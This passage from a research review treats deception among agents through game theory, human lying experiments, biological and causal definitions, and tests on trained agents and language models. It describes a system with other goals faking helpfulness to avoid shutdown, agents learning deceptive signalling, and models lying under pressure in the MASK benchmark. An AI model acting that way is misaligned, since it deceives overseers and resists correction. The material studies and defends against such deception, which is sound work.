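3. It compares its real total reward with the simulated totals. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so the receiver expects about 6 units over 12 rounds. A deceiver that pays 0.1 a round would give it 1.2.
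4. It rules out any type that fails either check and never reconsiders that type.
5. If no type remains, it stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and refuses every further offer.

The checks compare what happened with what would have happened if the sender were of a known type. The refusals also hurt the receiver, but they can still deter a second-order sender, because that sender can simulate the receiver and knows the receiver will carry out the threat.

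In the simulations, deceivers still posed as random senders but had to vary their offers and give the receiver more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Without the alarm, the receiver earned about 0.1 a round. Against a sender willing to keep as little as 0.1 for itself, the best settings doubled the receiver's earnings. A sender that insisted on keeping at least half usually set off the alarm early, and both sides then lost. Under most settings, the receiver then earned less than 0.1 a round.

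False alarms are the main weakness. With a truly random sender, even the most lenient settings lowered the receiver's average from 0.5 to about 0.4, and strict ones almost always caused a false alarm by the end. Even if a receiver could combine the best gain against deceivers, 0.1 a round, with the smallest loss to random senders, also 0.1, the alarm would help overall only if deceivers outnumbered random senders. It is therefore better suited to markets where most strange behaviour is deceptive.

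Alon and colleagues also tested the alarm in a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which one applies, but the column player never does. Both choose at the same moment, see each other's choice after each round and learn their payoffs only at the end. The row player's gains are:

| Game and row | Left | Middle | Right |
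|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose game 1 applies and the row player knows it. A zero-order row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays top, which gains 2 on average, compared with 2/3 for bottom. A first-order column player recognises game 1 from this choice, picks middle and loses nothing. A second-order row player therefore opens with bottom, as if game 2 applied. The first-order column player believes that it does, picks left and loses 4. A third-order column player recognises the bluff and picks right, so the row player loses 2 by playing bottom.

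Alon and colleagues then gave the alarm to the row player. The reward check is useless while the payoffs are hidden, but the column player's choices do not fit any opponent that the row player can model, so the row player switches to top, the row with the better worst case. The column player's best reply is middle, and both then gain nothing. An honest player would also choose top, so in this game the alarm ends the row player's bluff as well as its losses.

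A deceiver that knows how the alarm works can stay just within its limits, as the senders in the ultimatum game tried to do. The alarm therefore reduces the profit from deception without removing the motive. An agent using the alarm also takes every mismatch as a sign of an opponent it cannot model, although the cause may be a wrong assumption about an honest partner. Even a partner that pays much more than expected sets off the reward check. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the behaviour fits, which would allow a milder response to a small mismatch.

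### Does deception drive agents to reason more deeply?

If a target gains by reasoning one order more deeply than its deceiver, the deceiver has a reason to add an order too. Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, studied this in the Evolutionary Deception Game, where deceivers and investigators of deception vary in their order of theory of mind and evolutionary pressure determines which strategies become common. The game produced a cycle of dominance, and investigators had to reason one order above deceivers to dominate them. Higher orders affected deceivers and investigators differently, and the outcome also depended on population size and how agents learned from one another.

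Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* contrasts this arms race with its finding that deeper reasoning can harm the agent that uses it. The two results are compatible. An investigator in Sarkadi's game needs to be one level above the deceivers it meets, and the third-order receiver in Alon's ultimatum game does well against the opponent it expects but badly against simpler ones. In a population with agents of many orders, an agent would therefore benefit from recognising its partner's order as well as from reasoning at a high one.

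Other evidence suggests that an arms race would slow down. Fourth-order reasoning earned agents nothing extra in de Weerd and colleagues' rock–paper–scissors games, and it gave Alon and colleagues' buyer few new ways to deceive. The computation required also rises steeply. According to Alon and colleagues, each extra order multiplies the number of decision problems an agent must solve by the number of partner types it considers, so with three types, every order triples the work. Deception can plausibly push agents as far as the second or third order, but the case for an endless arms race is much weaker.

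### How deeply do people reason?

People seem to stop at about the depth where the simulated gains begin to fade. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average. The depth also varies with the opponent. According to *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher order*, earlier evidence suggested that people do not spontaneously use higher-order theory of mind in strategic games. But de Weerd and colleagues found in their 2017 experiments that people negotiating with a program did use second-order reasoning when the program could use it too.

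There is good evidence that people use theory of mind to plan deception. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who were better at lying also did better on story tasks that require theory of mind. The link may be causal, since children in a study cited by Alon and colleagues began to deceive constantly after researchers taught them theory-of-mind skills.

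People are much worse at recognising deception, as Bond and DePaulo's pooled results showed. But those results concern how well people judge statements, rather than how well they work out a rival's plan. People do reason about such plans in some simple games. De Weerd and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched for an object someone had hidden in one of four boxes. They tended to avoid the most conspicuous box, apparently because they thought the hider would expect them to look there first.

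The searchers knew they had an opponent, but the target of a lie often doesn't know this and has to suspect deception before it can reason about the deceiver's plan. This may explain much of the gap between planning deception and recognising it. If so, warning a buyer that the seller may be hiding something could help the buyer more than an extra order of theory of mind.

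## When does game theory predict that agents will lie?

Game theory treats lying as one of an agent's possible moves. It predicts that an agent will lie when lying benefits it more than telling the truth, given how the other side will respond. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) showed in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* that whether lying benefits an agent often depends more on the rules of the encounter than on the agents.

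### Hiding a letter and inventing one

In their model, two agents start at a post office, each with its own letters to deliver, and must return there. Each tries only to minimise the distance it walks. Before they leave, they can exchange letters so that they do not both walk down the same street. An agent's gain from a deal is the distance it would have walked alone minus the distance it walks under the deal. The agents choose the deal with the highest product of gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, and toss a coin between mirror-image deals. Neither can see the other's letters, so each begins by announcing its own, and it can lie about them.

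In one example, the post office and seven addresses lie on a ring road, each a kilometre from the next. Agent B has a letter for the address directly opposite the post office, so it would walk 8 km alone. Agent A has one letter for the address next door and another for an address 3 km away in the other direction, which also takes 8 km. If both are honest, a coin toss decides which agent carries all the letters round the ring. Each walks 4 km on average, which saves it 4 km.

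If A hides the letter for the address next door, it appears to need to walk only 6 km, so it can refuse any deal that sends it round the whole ring. The only efficient deal left is for B to take both declared letters, which adds nothing to B's 8 km. A then walks 2 km to deliver the hidden letter and gains 6 km instead of 4, while B gains nothing and never finds out about the lie.

This lie benefits A only because the agents must divide up whole letters. Suppose they can also bargain over the odds of the coin toss, choosing odds that give both the same apparent gain. A then carries all the declared letters with probability 3/8. It walks 8 km in that case and 2 km otherwise, for an average of 4.25 km. Its real gain is 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it would get by being honest.

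An agent can also invent a letter. In a simplified version of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, agents A and B each have letters for the same two addresses, one 2 km west of the post office and one 1 km east. Alone, each would walk 6 km. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes west and saves 2 km and who goes east and saves 4 km, so each saves 3 km on average. But if A claims to have another letter for a house 3 km beyond the eastern address, B will not take the eastern route, which now seems to be 8 km long. A therefore gets that route, turns back after 1 km and saves 4 km.

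Bargaining over the odds of who delivers everything can expose this lie. A claims to need 12 km, so the odds that equalise the apparent gains make it deliver everything with probability 3/4. In the remaining quarter of cases, B has to deliver everything and discovers the lie when it asks for a letter that does not exist. Even without a penalty, A would lose by lying, because it would walk 6 km three-quarters of the time and gain only 1.5 km on average.

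Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that if agents always agree to let a weighted coin decide who does all the work, no lie is both profitable and certain to escape discovery. The proof assumes that agents keep their agreements. Honesty is an equilibrium only if the penalty for a discovered lie is also large enough to deter agents from lying whenever they might escape discovery.

An invented letter is harder to expose if A can quickly write one when B asks for it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, call such an invented task a decoy. They find that decoys often benefit the liar in delivery problems, even when it does not know all of the other agent's letters. With a weighted coin, no lie benefits the liar if adding a task to a longer list never adds more work than adding it to a shorter list contained in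 it. Sending faxes meets this condition when the only work counted is connecting to each city. Delivering letters does not, because an address may be on the best short route but far from the best long one. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* reports the same contrast for decoys in groups of more than two agents.

Agents that divide up letters to deliver can only help each other, but in a blocks world their goals can conflict. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied a blocks world and again found that some lies benefit the liar. Changing the rules can remove the incentive for certain lies, as auctions designed for truthfulness do, but the same rules may not work for every kind of task.

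### How much can a biased adviser say?

Agent A's announcement affects which deals B can accept, but often a message only changes what the hearer believes. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of such "cheap talk", in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs, are not binding and cannot be checked.

Suppose an adviser's program knows the quality of a car, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The buyer's program receives the adviser's message and bids on the same scale. The buyer wants the bid to equal the quality. The adviser, who earns a commission, wants the bid to be 0.1 higher than the quality. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual bid and the bid it wants.

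Exact honesty is not stable. If the buyer believed every number it heard, the adviser would add 0.1. If the buyer expected this and subtracted 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2. But vague messages can be stable. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the quality is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The buyer's best reply is to bid the middle of each range, 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

The adviser has no reason to break this rule. At a quality of 0.3, it wants a bid of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between the two words. At 0.2, it wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "low". At 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high".

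The same reasoning limits the number of informative messages. Suppose one range runs from *l* to *a* and the next from *a* to *u*, and the adviser's bias is *b*. At the boundary, the bid the adviser wants, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two bids it can obtain, (*l* + *a*)/2 and (*a* + *u*)/2. This gives *u* − *a* = (*a* − *l*) + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, the lengths of two ranges must differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges would have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two ranges do not fit, and the adviser's messages carry no information.

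Hearing only "low" or "high" still helps the buyer. Without any message, the buyer bids 0.5 and its average squared error is 0.083. The two-word message reduces this error to 0.031. The adviser's average loss is then 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the buyer always knew the true quality. The adviser would therefore gain on average by binding itself to tell the exact truth, but without a way to do so, the buyer would not believe its promise.

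### Why would anyone believe a biased message?

The buyer in this equilibrium interprets both words correctly. Nothing would change if the adviser said "superb" instead of "high" for every car above 0.3, because the buyer would know how little the word meant. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes inflated product claims and letters of recommendation in this way. If the audience expects the exaggeration and discounts it fully, the claims are lies that deceive nobody.

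When the two sides' interests are completely opposed, the receiver ignores the message in any equilibrium. An informative message would help the receiver and so hurt the sender, who would do better to send an uninformative one. Yet people fall for messages from enemies and from advisers with obvious conflicts of interest. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) gives the example of Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch. On a scale from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), he gave no internet stock a 4 or 5 during the bubble of 1999 to 2001. He kept a favourable rating on one company as its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, while disparaging it in a private email. Rational investors would have allowed for the inflation in his ratings and would not have been systematically misled.

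Defining lying, deception and harm separately removes part of the puzzle. Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. The sender's intention is irrelevant, so irony usually counts as a lie, which it does not under Sakama and colleagues' definition. Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay in which people judged whether characters in eight stories had lied. Their judgements depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement to be false, but also on whether it was actually false and whether the speaker intended to deceive.

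A message is deceptive, in Sobel's sense, if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. The three can come apart:

| Message | Lie? | Deceptive? | Damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inflated reference that the reader fully discounts | Yes | No | No |
| "A mechanic passed this car in March", when the gearbox failed in April | No | Yes | Yes, if the buyer then buys the car |
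| A false warning that a computer is guarded | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the attacker withdraws |
| "High" for a car of quality 0.35 | No | No | Yes |

The last row comes from the adviser's equilibrium. For a car of quality 0.35, the buyer would do better bidding 0.15 than 0.65. But "high" is true, and "low" would have ruled out the real quality, so "high" harms the buyer without deceiving it. This happens whenever the quality is between 0.3 and 0.4, which is a tenth of the time. The buyer knows this and accepts it, because ignoring the adviser would be worse.

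The false warning comes from Cranford and colleagues' cybersecurity game. Half of the warnings about the computer described earlier were false, so a rational player who saw one would correctly give even odds that the computer was guarded. But when the computer was unguarded, the absence of a warning would have revealed this, so the false warning deceived the player on that turn. Bluffing in poker works the same way, because opponents know that some large bets come from weak hands but not which ones. A rational target can therefore be deceived on particular occasions, as long as its beliefs are right on average.

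### How can a target be wrong on average?

To explain why investors took Blodget's ratings at face value, a model has to drop some part of equilibrium. One option is to assume that some receivers take messages literally. Crawford applied this idea to the Allied landings of June 1944 in a 2003 article. His model includes both fully rational players and simple ones who believe messages or mechanically reverse them. The Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy, and Calais was the better target if undefended. They placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest Calais, then landed in Normandy.

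If the Germans were likely to believe the fake army, the Allies would have done better to threaten Normandy and land at Calais. An example with made-up numbers shows why they might still have preferred to land in Normandy. Suppose an undefended landing is worth 2 at Calais and 1 in Normandy, and a defended landing is worth nothing. There is a 30% chance that the Germans take the message literally, and a 70% chance that they defend Calais whatever they hear, because a less subtle enemy would attack there. Threatening Normandy and landing at Calais works only against literal believers, so it is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Threatening Calais and landing in Normandy works in both cases, so it is worth 1. But the fake army fools only the literal believers in this example, and most of the advantage comes from the chance that the Germans would defend Calais anyway. Crawford admits that the real history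 was much more complex.

A true message can also mislead if the receiver takes it for a bluff. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the fleeing general Cao Cao can take an easy road or an awful one. His pursuer Kongming waits on the awful road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. The cautious dealer in Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 model misled its sceptical buyer in the same way, but by accident.

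David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel (2010) kept the assumption that targets know true facts about deceivers, but made those facts coarse. Suppose half of all sellers are honest. The other half are crafty and answer nine minor questions truthfully, then lie about the gearbox. A buyer knows, correctly, that crafty sellers tell the truth 90% of the time, but assumes that this rate applies equally to every question. It therefore thinks a crafty seller would answer nine questions truthfully only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the time. After nine true answers, it puts the chance that the seller is honest at 1 / (1 + 0.39), or about 72%, and the chance that the tenth answer is true at 97%. The real chance is 50%, since every seller gives nine true answers. The buyer is wrong on average, and the crafty seller has a reason to answer minor questions truthfully.

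In a third kind of model, the players do not agree on what game they are playing. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) mentions hypergames, which allow for uncertainty about which game is being played and can represent misperception and deception. For example, a buyer may trust an inspection of a gearbox, unaware that the seller can swap the gearbox afterwards. Paying for the inspection is a good move in the game the buyer believes they are playing, and reasoning about that game cannot reveal the swap because the game does not include it.

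Some of these explanations are easier to refute than others. An experimenter can estimate how many receivers take messages literally, or ask buyers what they know about sellers' habits. A hypergame can fit almost any successful deception, because the modeller can always assume the target saw the game in a way that made its mistake reasonable. Hypergames are more useful for planning a deception or a defence, when the planner already knows which moves the other side has overlooked.

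### When does faking cost too much?

Cheap talk is easy to fake because a false message costs the sender no more than a true one. A signal can remain honest if it costs a liar more than the liar would gain from it. Suppose a seller can offer a one-year warranty on a car's gearbox, and a repair costs $2,000. If a sound gearbox has a 5% chance of failing and a slipping one has an 80% chance, the warranty costs an honest seller $100 on average and a dishonest one $1,600. If the warranty raises the price of the car by $1,000, the honest seller gains $900 by offering it and the dishonest one would lose $600. Buyers can then take the warranty as evidence that the gearbox is sound, even if they don't trust the seller. If it raised the price by $2,000, the dishonest seller would gain $400 by offering it too, so buyers could no longer infer from the warranty that the gearbox is sound.

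Here too, the honest seller has to pay $100 to prove something true. In the best-known case, Michael Spence's model of education, able workers study to show employers that they are able, even if they learn nothing useful. Sobel calls such behaviour a charade, an act the sender would not perform if the receiver already knew the truth, but it does not deceive the employer.

Ward and colleagues give an example in which helpful behaviour is a poor signal of an AI system's goals because faking it lowers the system's payoff too little. A human overseer can switch the system off and thinks it is equally likely to share human goals or not. A system that shares those goals gains 1 by helping people and loses 1 by not helping. A system with other goals loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Either kind gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the overseer switches it off. If the overseer switches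 off any system that does not help, a system with other goals gives up 2 by helping but gains 20 by staying on. Both kinds therefore help, and the overseer learns nothing about their goals. Helping would be good evidence of shared goals only if it lowered the payoff of a system with other goals by more than 20.

Proof works differently from a costly signal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose cars come in five equally common grades, worth $1,000 to $5,000, and every seller has a certificate of its car's grade that it can hide but not forge. If all the sellers stayed silent, buyers would offer the average value, $3,000. Sellers of $4,000 and $5,000 cars would then show their certificates, and the average value of the remaining cars would fall to $2,000. Sellers of $3,000 cars would show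 theirs next, followed by sellers of $2,000 cars, so buyers would know that any seller who stayed silent had a car of the worst grade.

This argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. If some sellers never had their car inspected, a seller with a bad certificate can pass as one of them. Sobel points out that incomplete disclosure can then be the only equilibrium, and he considers it deceptive because the sender could have revealed the whole truth. To stop deception by silence, whoever designs the market therefore has to make inspections compulsory, or at least let buyers see whether a car has been inspected.

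### How often do people lie when it pays?

Uri Gneezy tested this in an experiment published in 2005. A sender knew how much each of two options would pay the sender and a receiver. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more. The receiver, who did not know the amounts, then chose an option. In a comparison without messages, other people chose between the same pairs of payments.

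| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who chose the selfish option without having to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Receivers followed the message 78% of the time, so a sender who cared only about money should always have lied. Many did not lie, and senders lied less when the lie would cost the receiver more. Concern for the receiver is only part of the explanation, because the last column shows that many people who would take the money were unwilling to lie for it.

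Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik reanalysed these results in 2009 and argued that they are consistent with two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. Dividing the share who lied by the share who chose the selfish option gives 55%, 40% and 58%, which fits this explanation reasonably well. If about half of people never lie, a larger loss to the receiver reduces lying only because fewer people want the selfish result. Hurkens and Kartik's own, broadly similar experiments did not rule out this explanation either.

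Later evidence from other tasks also shows that people lie less than they could. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies in which people privately observed something such as a die roll and earned more for reporting certain results. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. These tasks have no receiver for a lie to mislead into a bad choice, so they measure reluctance to lie rather than skill or success in deceiving.

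Crawford likewise notes that senders tend to be more truthful, and receivers more credulous, than equilibrium predicts. If many senders are honest even when lying would pay, it is sensible to believe them, and the remaining liars profit from that trust. A designer cannot assume that artificial agents will behave this way, because a program that only maximises its owner's profit has no tendency to avoid lying unless someone builds it in or training produces it.

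### How does an agent find a lie that works?

Game theory can explain when a lie benefits the liar and when a target will believe it, but it usually assumes the list of possible lies is already known. In the example of the invented letter, A's imaginary house was 3 km beyond the eastern address. A house only 1 km beyond it would have been a bad choice, because the eastern route would then have seemed 4 km long, the same as the western one. B would have been willing to take the eastern route, and a coin toss would have given B the imaginary letter half the time. To find a good lie, A needs to know the map, B's letters and the longest route B would accept.

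Carrero, Rodríguez and Rubio (2020), in *Measuring the benefits of lying in MARA under egalitarian social welfare*, studied this search directly. In their model, each agent tells a mediator how much it values each of several resources, and the mediator divides them so that the least satisfied agent is as satisfied as possible. With no limits on what agents may claim, the best lie is to claim to value everything at almost nothing, so that the liar always seems the least satisfied. In their example with four agents and ten resources, such a liar could expect to get seven resources, leaving the other three agents with one each.

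Carrero and colleagues then required each agent's stated values to add up to 100. A liar that understates the value of one resource must overstate another, and may receive the wrong one. None of the ready-made lying strategies they tested benefited the liar. They also used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly changes and combines its best candidates, to find the best lie against an estimate of what the other agents would say. Even a slight error in that estimate made this lie worse than telling the truth.

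Searching for a profitable lie also takes a lot of computation, because the liar has to work out how the mediator would divide the resources for each possible lie, and no known method does this quickly in every case. A lie can therefore be profitable in principle but too hard to find, or too risky to use with imperfect information. An equilibrium analysis that assumes unlimited reasoning leaves out these obstacles, which may weaken as agents get more computing power and better information about one another.

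Belief-desire-intention models, by contrast, search for a message but take the motive to deceive as given. A program that combined them with game theory could use its model of the buyer to list possible messages, estimate the profit and risk of each, and tell the truth unless a lie was worth more.

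## Can an agent deceive without explicit beliefs or intentions?

The logical definitions and the BDI models identify deception from an agent's beliefs and intentions. This works if a program stores a belief such as "the gearbox slips" as a line of text, but most modern agents learn their behaviour from data. A language model, for example, consists of billions of numbers, with no list of beliefs or plans. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues also point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Some researchers therefore ask why a misleading message or trait exists, and others ask how an agent would behave if its circumstances changed.

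### Fireflies, stick insects and warning lights

Biologists faced this problem early, because animals that probably have no intentions still mislead one another. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists usually call a signal deceptive if it misleads and harms the receiver while benefiting the sender.

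In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms made this idea precise with signalling games. Only the sender knows the state of the world, as with the biased car adviser, and the receiver acts on the sender's signal. Anything with payoffs and a rule for responding can be a player, so the theory applies to insects and simple devices as well as people.

Skyrms measures the information a signal carries about a state by comparing the state's probability before and after the signal. A flash that raises the probability that a mate is nearby from 20% to 80% carries log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits of information about that state. If the sender is a predator, the flash has made a false state more probable, which Skyrms calls misinformation. Misinformation is deceptive if it systematically leaves the sender better off, and the receiver worse off, than the receiver's best response to the true state would.

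Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reject several parts of this definition, because a stick insect deceives birds without sending any signal and people tell white lies that help the hearer, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Artiga and Paternotte looked for animals that deceive generously but found none, so they invented examples. Their objection to requiring that deception benefit the deceiver and harm the target is therefore stronger for people than for fireflies. It also matters for artificial agents, since Castelfranchi's assistants, which mislead users for the users' own good, would not count as deceivers if deception had to harm its target.

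Their own definition relies on a trait's function, meaning the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A trait or message is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Functions can come from natural selection or from someone's intention.

If a gearbox slips but its warning light stays dark, the light is deceptive if the seller disconnected it to fool buyers, but merely faulty if a wire corroded. The buyer forms the same false belief in both cases, and the light has no beliefs in either. Training could presumably create functions much as natural selection does. If a sales program learned to call gearboxes sound because the buyers it misled paid more, then the function of that message is to mislead buyers. To establish this, a researcher would have to study how the program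 learned the message as well as what it does now.

Critics replied that "misinform" was ambiguous. It may exclude insects as targets if it means causing a false belief, but in Skyrms's sense it covers any signal that leaves the receiver in some doubt, because such a signal can make a false possibility more probable. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) responds by requiring a deceptive trait to have the function of producing or maintaining a false representation by partly copying something else, as a stick insect copies a twig or a liar copies an honest speaker. Merely hiding the truth no longer counts as deception. This definition answers the critics, but it removes mental states only from the deceiver. A researcher still has to decide what the target represents, which is difficult if the target is a trained program.

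### Finding belief and intention in behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define belief and intention by behaviour, for both the deceiver and the target. A structural causal game represents a game as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Some arrows run from causes to effects, and others show what each agent can see when it decides. A researcher can alter the graph, for example by letting an agent see something that was hidden from it, and work out how that agent's decision would change.

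Their main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees only this decision, then attacks or holds back. The target gains 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or holds back against a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked. It also gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

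In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending. By retreating it would provoke an attack and get only 1. A target that sees a defence gains 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Now suppose that the signaller is in fact weak. The definition applies as follows:

1. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true and would have acted differently had it known it was false. The target holds back, as it would if it knew that the signaller was strong. If the target could see the signaller's weakness, it would attack. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong.
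2. An agent intends to influence something if it would have chosen differently had the effect already been certain. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
3. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on its strength. By the test in step 1, it does not believe that it is strong.

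Under one definition, a signaller deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief. The definition excludes a submarine whose correct message about a minefield arrives garbled, because the sender did not intend the false belief. It also excludes a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call in good faith.

The behavioural test has some odd results. By the same reasoning as in step 3, the weak signaller does not believe that it is weak either, although it has seen its own strength. The definition therefore cannot settle whether the signaller's defence is closer to a lie or to bullshit. The test also counts caution as belief. A buyer that is 90% sure a gearbox is sound might still refuse the car for a desert crossing. It acts as though it knew the gearbox slipped, and would have bought the car had it known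 the gearbox was sound, so by this definition it believes that the gearbox slips. Ward and colleagues accept that a measure with degrees of belief might be more precise, but argue that what an agent acts on is the right notion when others are trying to influence its behaviour.

### First tests on trained agents

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained simple learning agents in the war game and one other game. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned the deceptive strategy in both.

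In the second game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2), and the target bets on it after hearing the signaller's report. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number instead (0 after 2). The target does best to follow every report, because 90% of them are true even if the signaller lies whenever it would gain more by lying.

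The researchers compared two safeguards. The first removed the signaller's influence on the target during training. This made the signaller honest in the war game, but in the number game it learned nothing, because influencing the target was its only way to gain. The second, called shielding, started from an honest strategy and accepted a better one only if it passed a deception check in every possible situation. It produced the best honest strategy in both games. However, the games lasted one step, the target never changed its strategy, and checking every situation would soon become impractical in larger games.

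Ward and colleagues refined the test for intention in 2024. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car, which is inside. Under their test, Bob intends to get the money because he would not start the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

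They applied this test to agents that earlier researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When they put a coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it had intended to get the coin.

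They also gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple". GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the substance and claimed to know how to make it already. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. More plausibly, the name revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm. A sentence meant to guarantee one outcome can therefore have other effects. These demonstrations used single exchanges and tested intention rather than deception.

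### Do language models contradict their own beliefs?

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs on a larger scale in *The MASK Benchmark*, putting 30 models in about 1,500 situations that gave them a reason to state something false. They also asked each model about the same fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If a model's neutral answers were inconsistent, the researchers recorded that it had no belief and did not count its statement under pressure as a lie. Otherwise, they counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answer.

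Among the ten leading models with listed results, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts and gave more consistent neutral answers, but tended to lie more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% for accuracy but 69% for honesty, so ignorance alone cannot explain its false statements. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

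Consistent answers to a few questions are fairly weak evidence of a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a harder test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 answers, including a probability and 13 decisions, and checked whether a single degree of belief could explain all 16.

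For the most capable models, the number inferred from some answers largely predicted the others. Using it, the researchers ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much worse for small models, which also changed their decisions when the researchers reworded a problem. For example, acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, but small models often took the bet only at higher confidence. Rewording had almost no effect on the strongest models' decisions.

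Smolin and Wilder cite other recent studies in which models' actions did not match their stated confidence. Their own experiments tested whether models' beliefs are coherent, but not whether models lie about them, because the prompts gave models no reason to misreport anything. Still, the results support the MASK test's assumption that capable models have beliefs that their statements can contradict.

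They also had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came first. A model's belief may therefore change within a conversation, and its neutral answer may not be what it believes when it makes a statement under pressure. This is probably a small problem for the well-established facts in the MASK test, but a larger one for a seller's agent judging an uncertain defect.

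### Do functional definitions find too much deception?

The definitions disagree about several cases:

| Case | Skyrms | Artiga and Paternotte, 2023 | Ward and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A *Photuris* female imitates a mating flash | Deception | Deception | Deception only if she would stop once a male was certain to come |
| A stick insect looks like a twig | Not deception, as it sends no signal | Deception | Not deception, as it does not choose its shape |
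| A white lie costs the liar and helps the target | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
| The weak signaller defends in the war game | Not deception, as the probability of strength stays at 90% | Deception, if it defends in order to seem strong | Deception |
| Among mostly honest sellers, a program calls slipping gearboxes sound out of habit | Deception | Deception, if it learned the habit because it misled buyers | Not deception, if it would say the same when the sale was certain |

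Critics say that functional definitions include too much, and camouflage is the usual example. Under Artiga and Paternotte's first definition, an insect that blends into bark could deceive a bird just by keeping it from learning something. Their second definition requires the bird to hold a false representation, such as "there is no prey here". A definition that Ward and colleagues published in 2022 is even broader and refers to neither beliefs nor intentions. It covers an AI system that misleads a person only as a side effect of trying to make accurate predictions. Honest error is a weaker objection, since functional and intentional definitions both exclude it.

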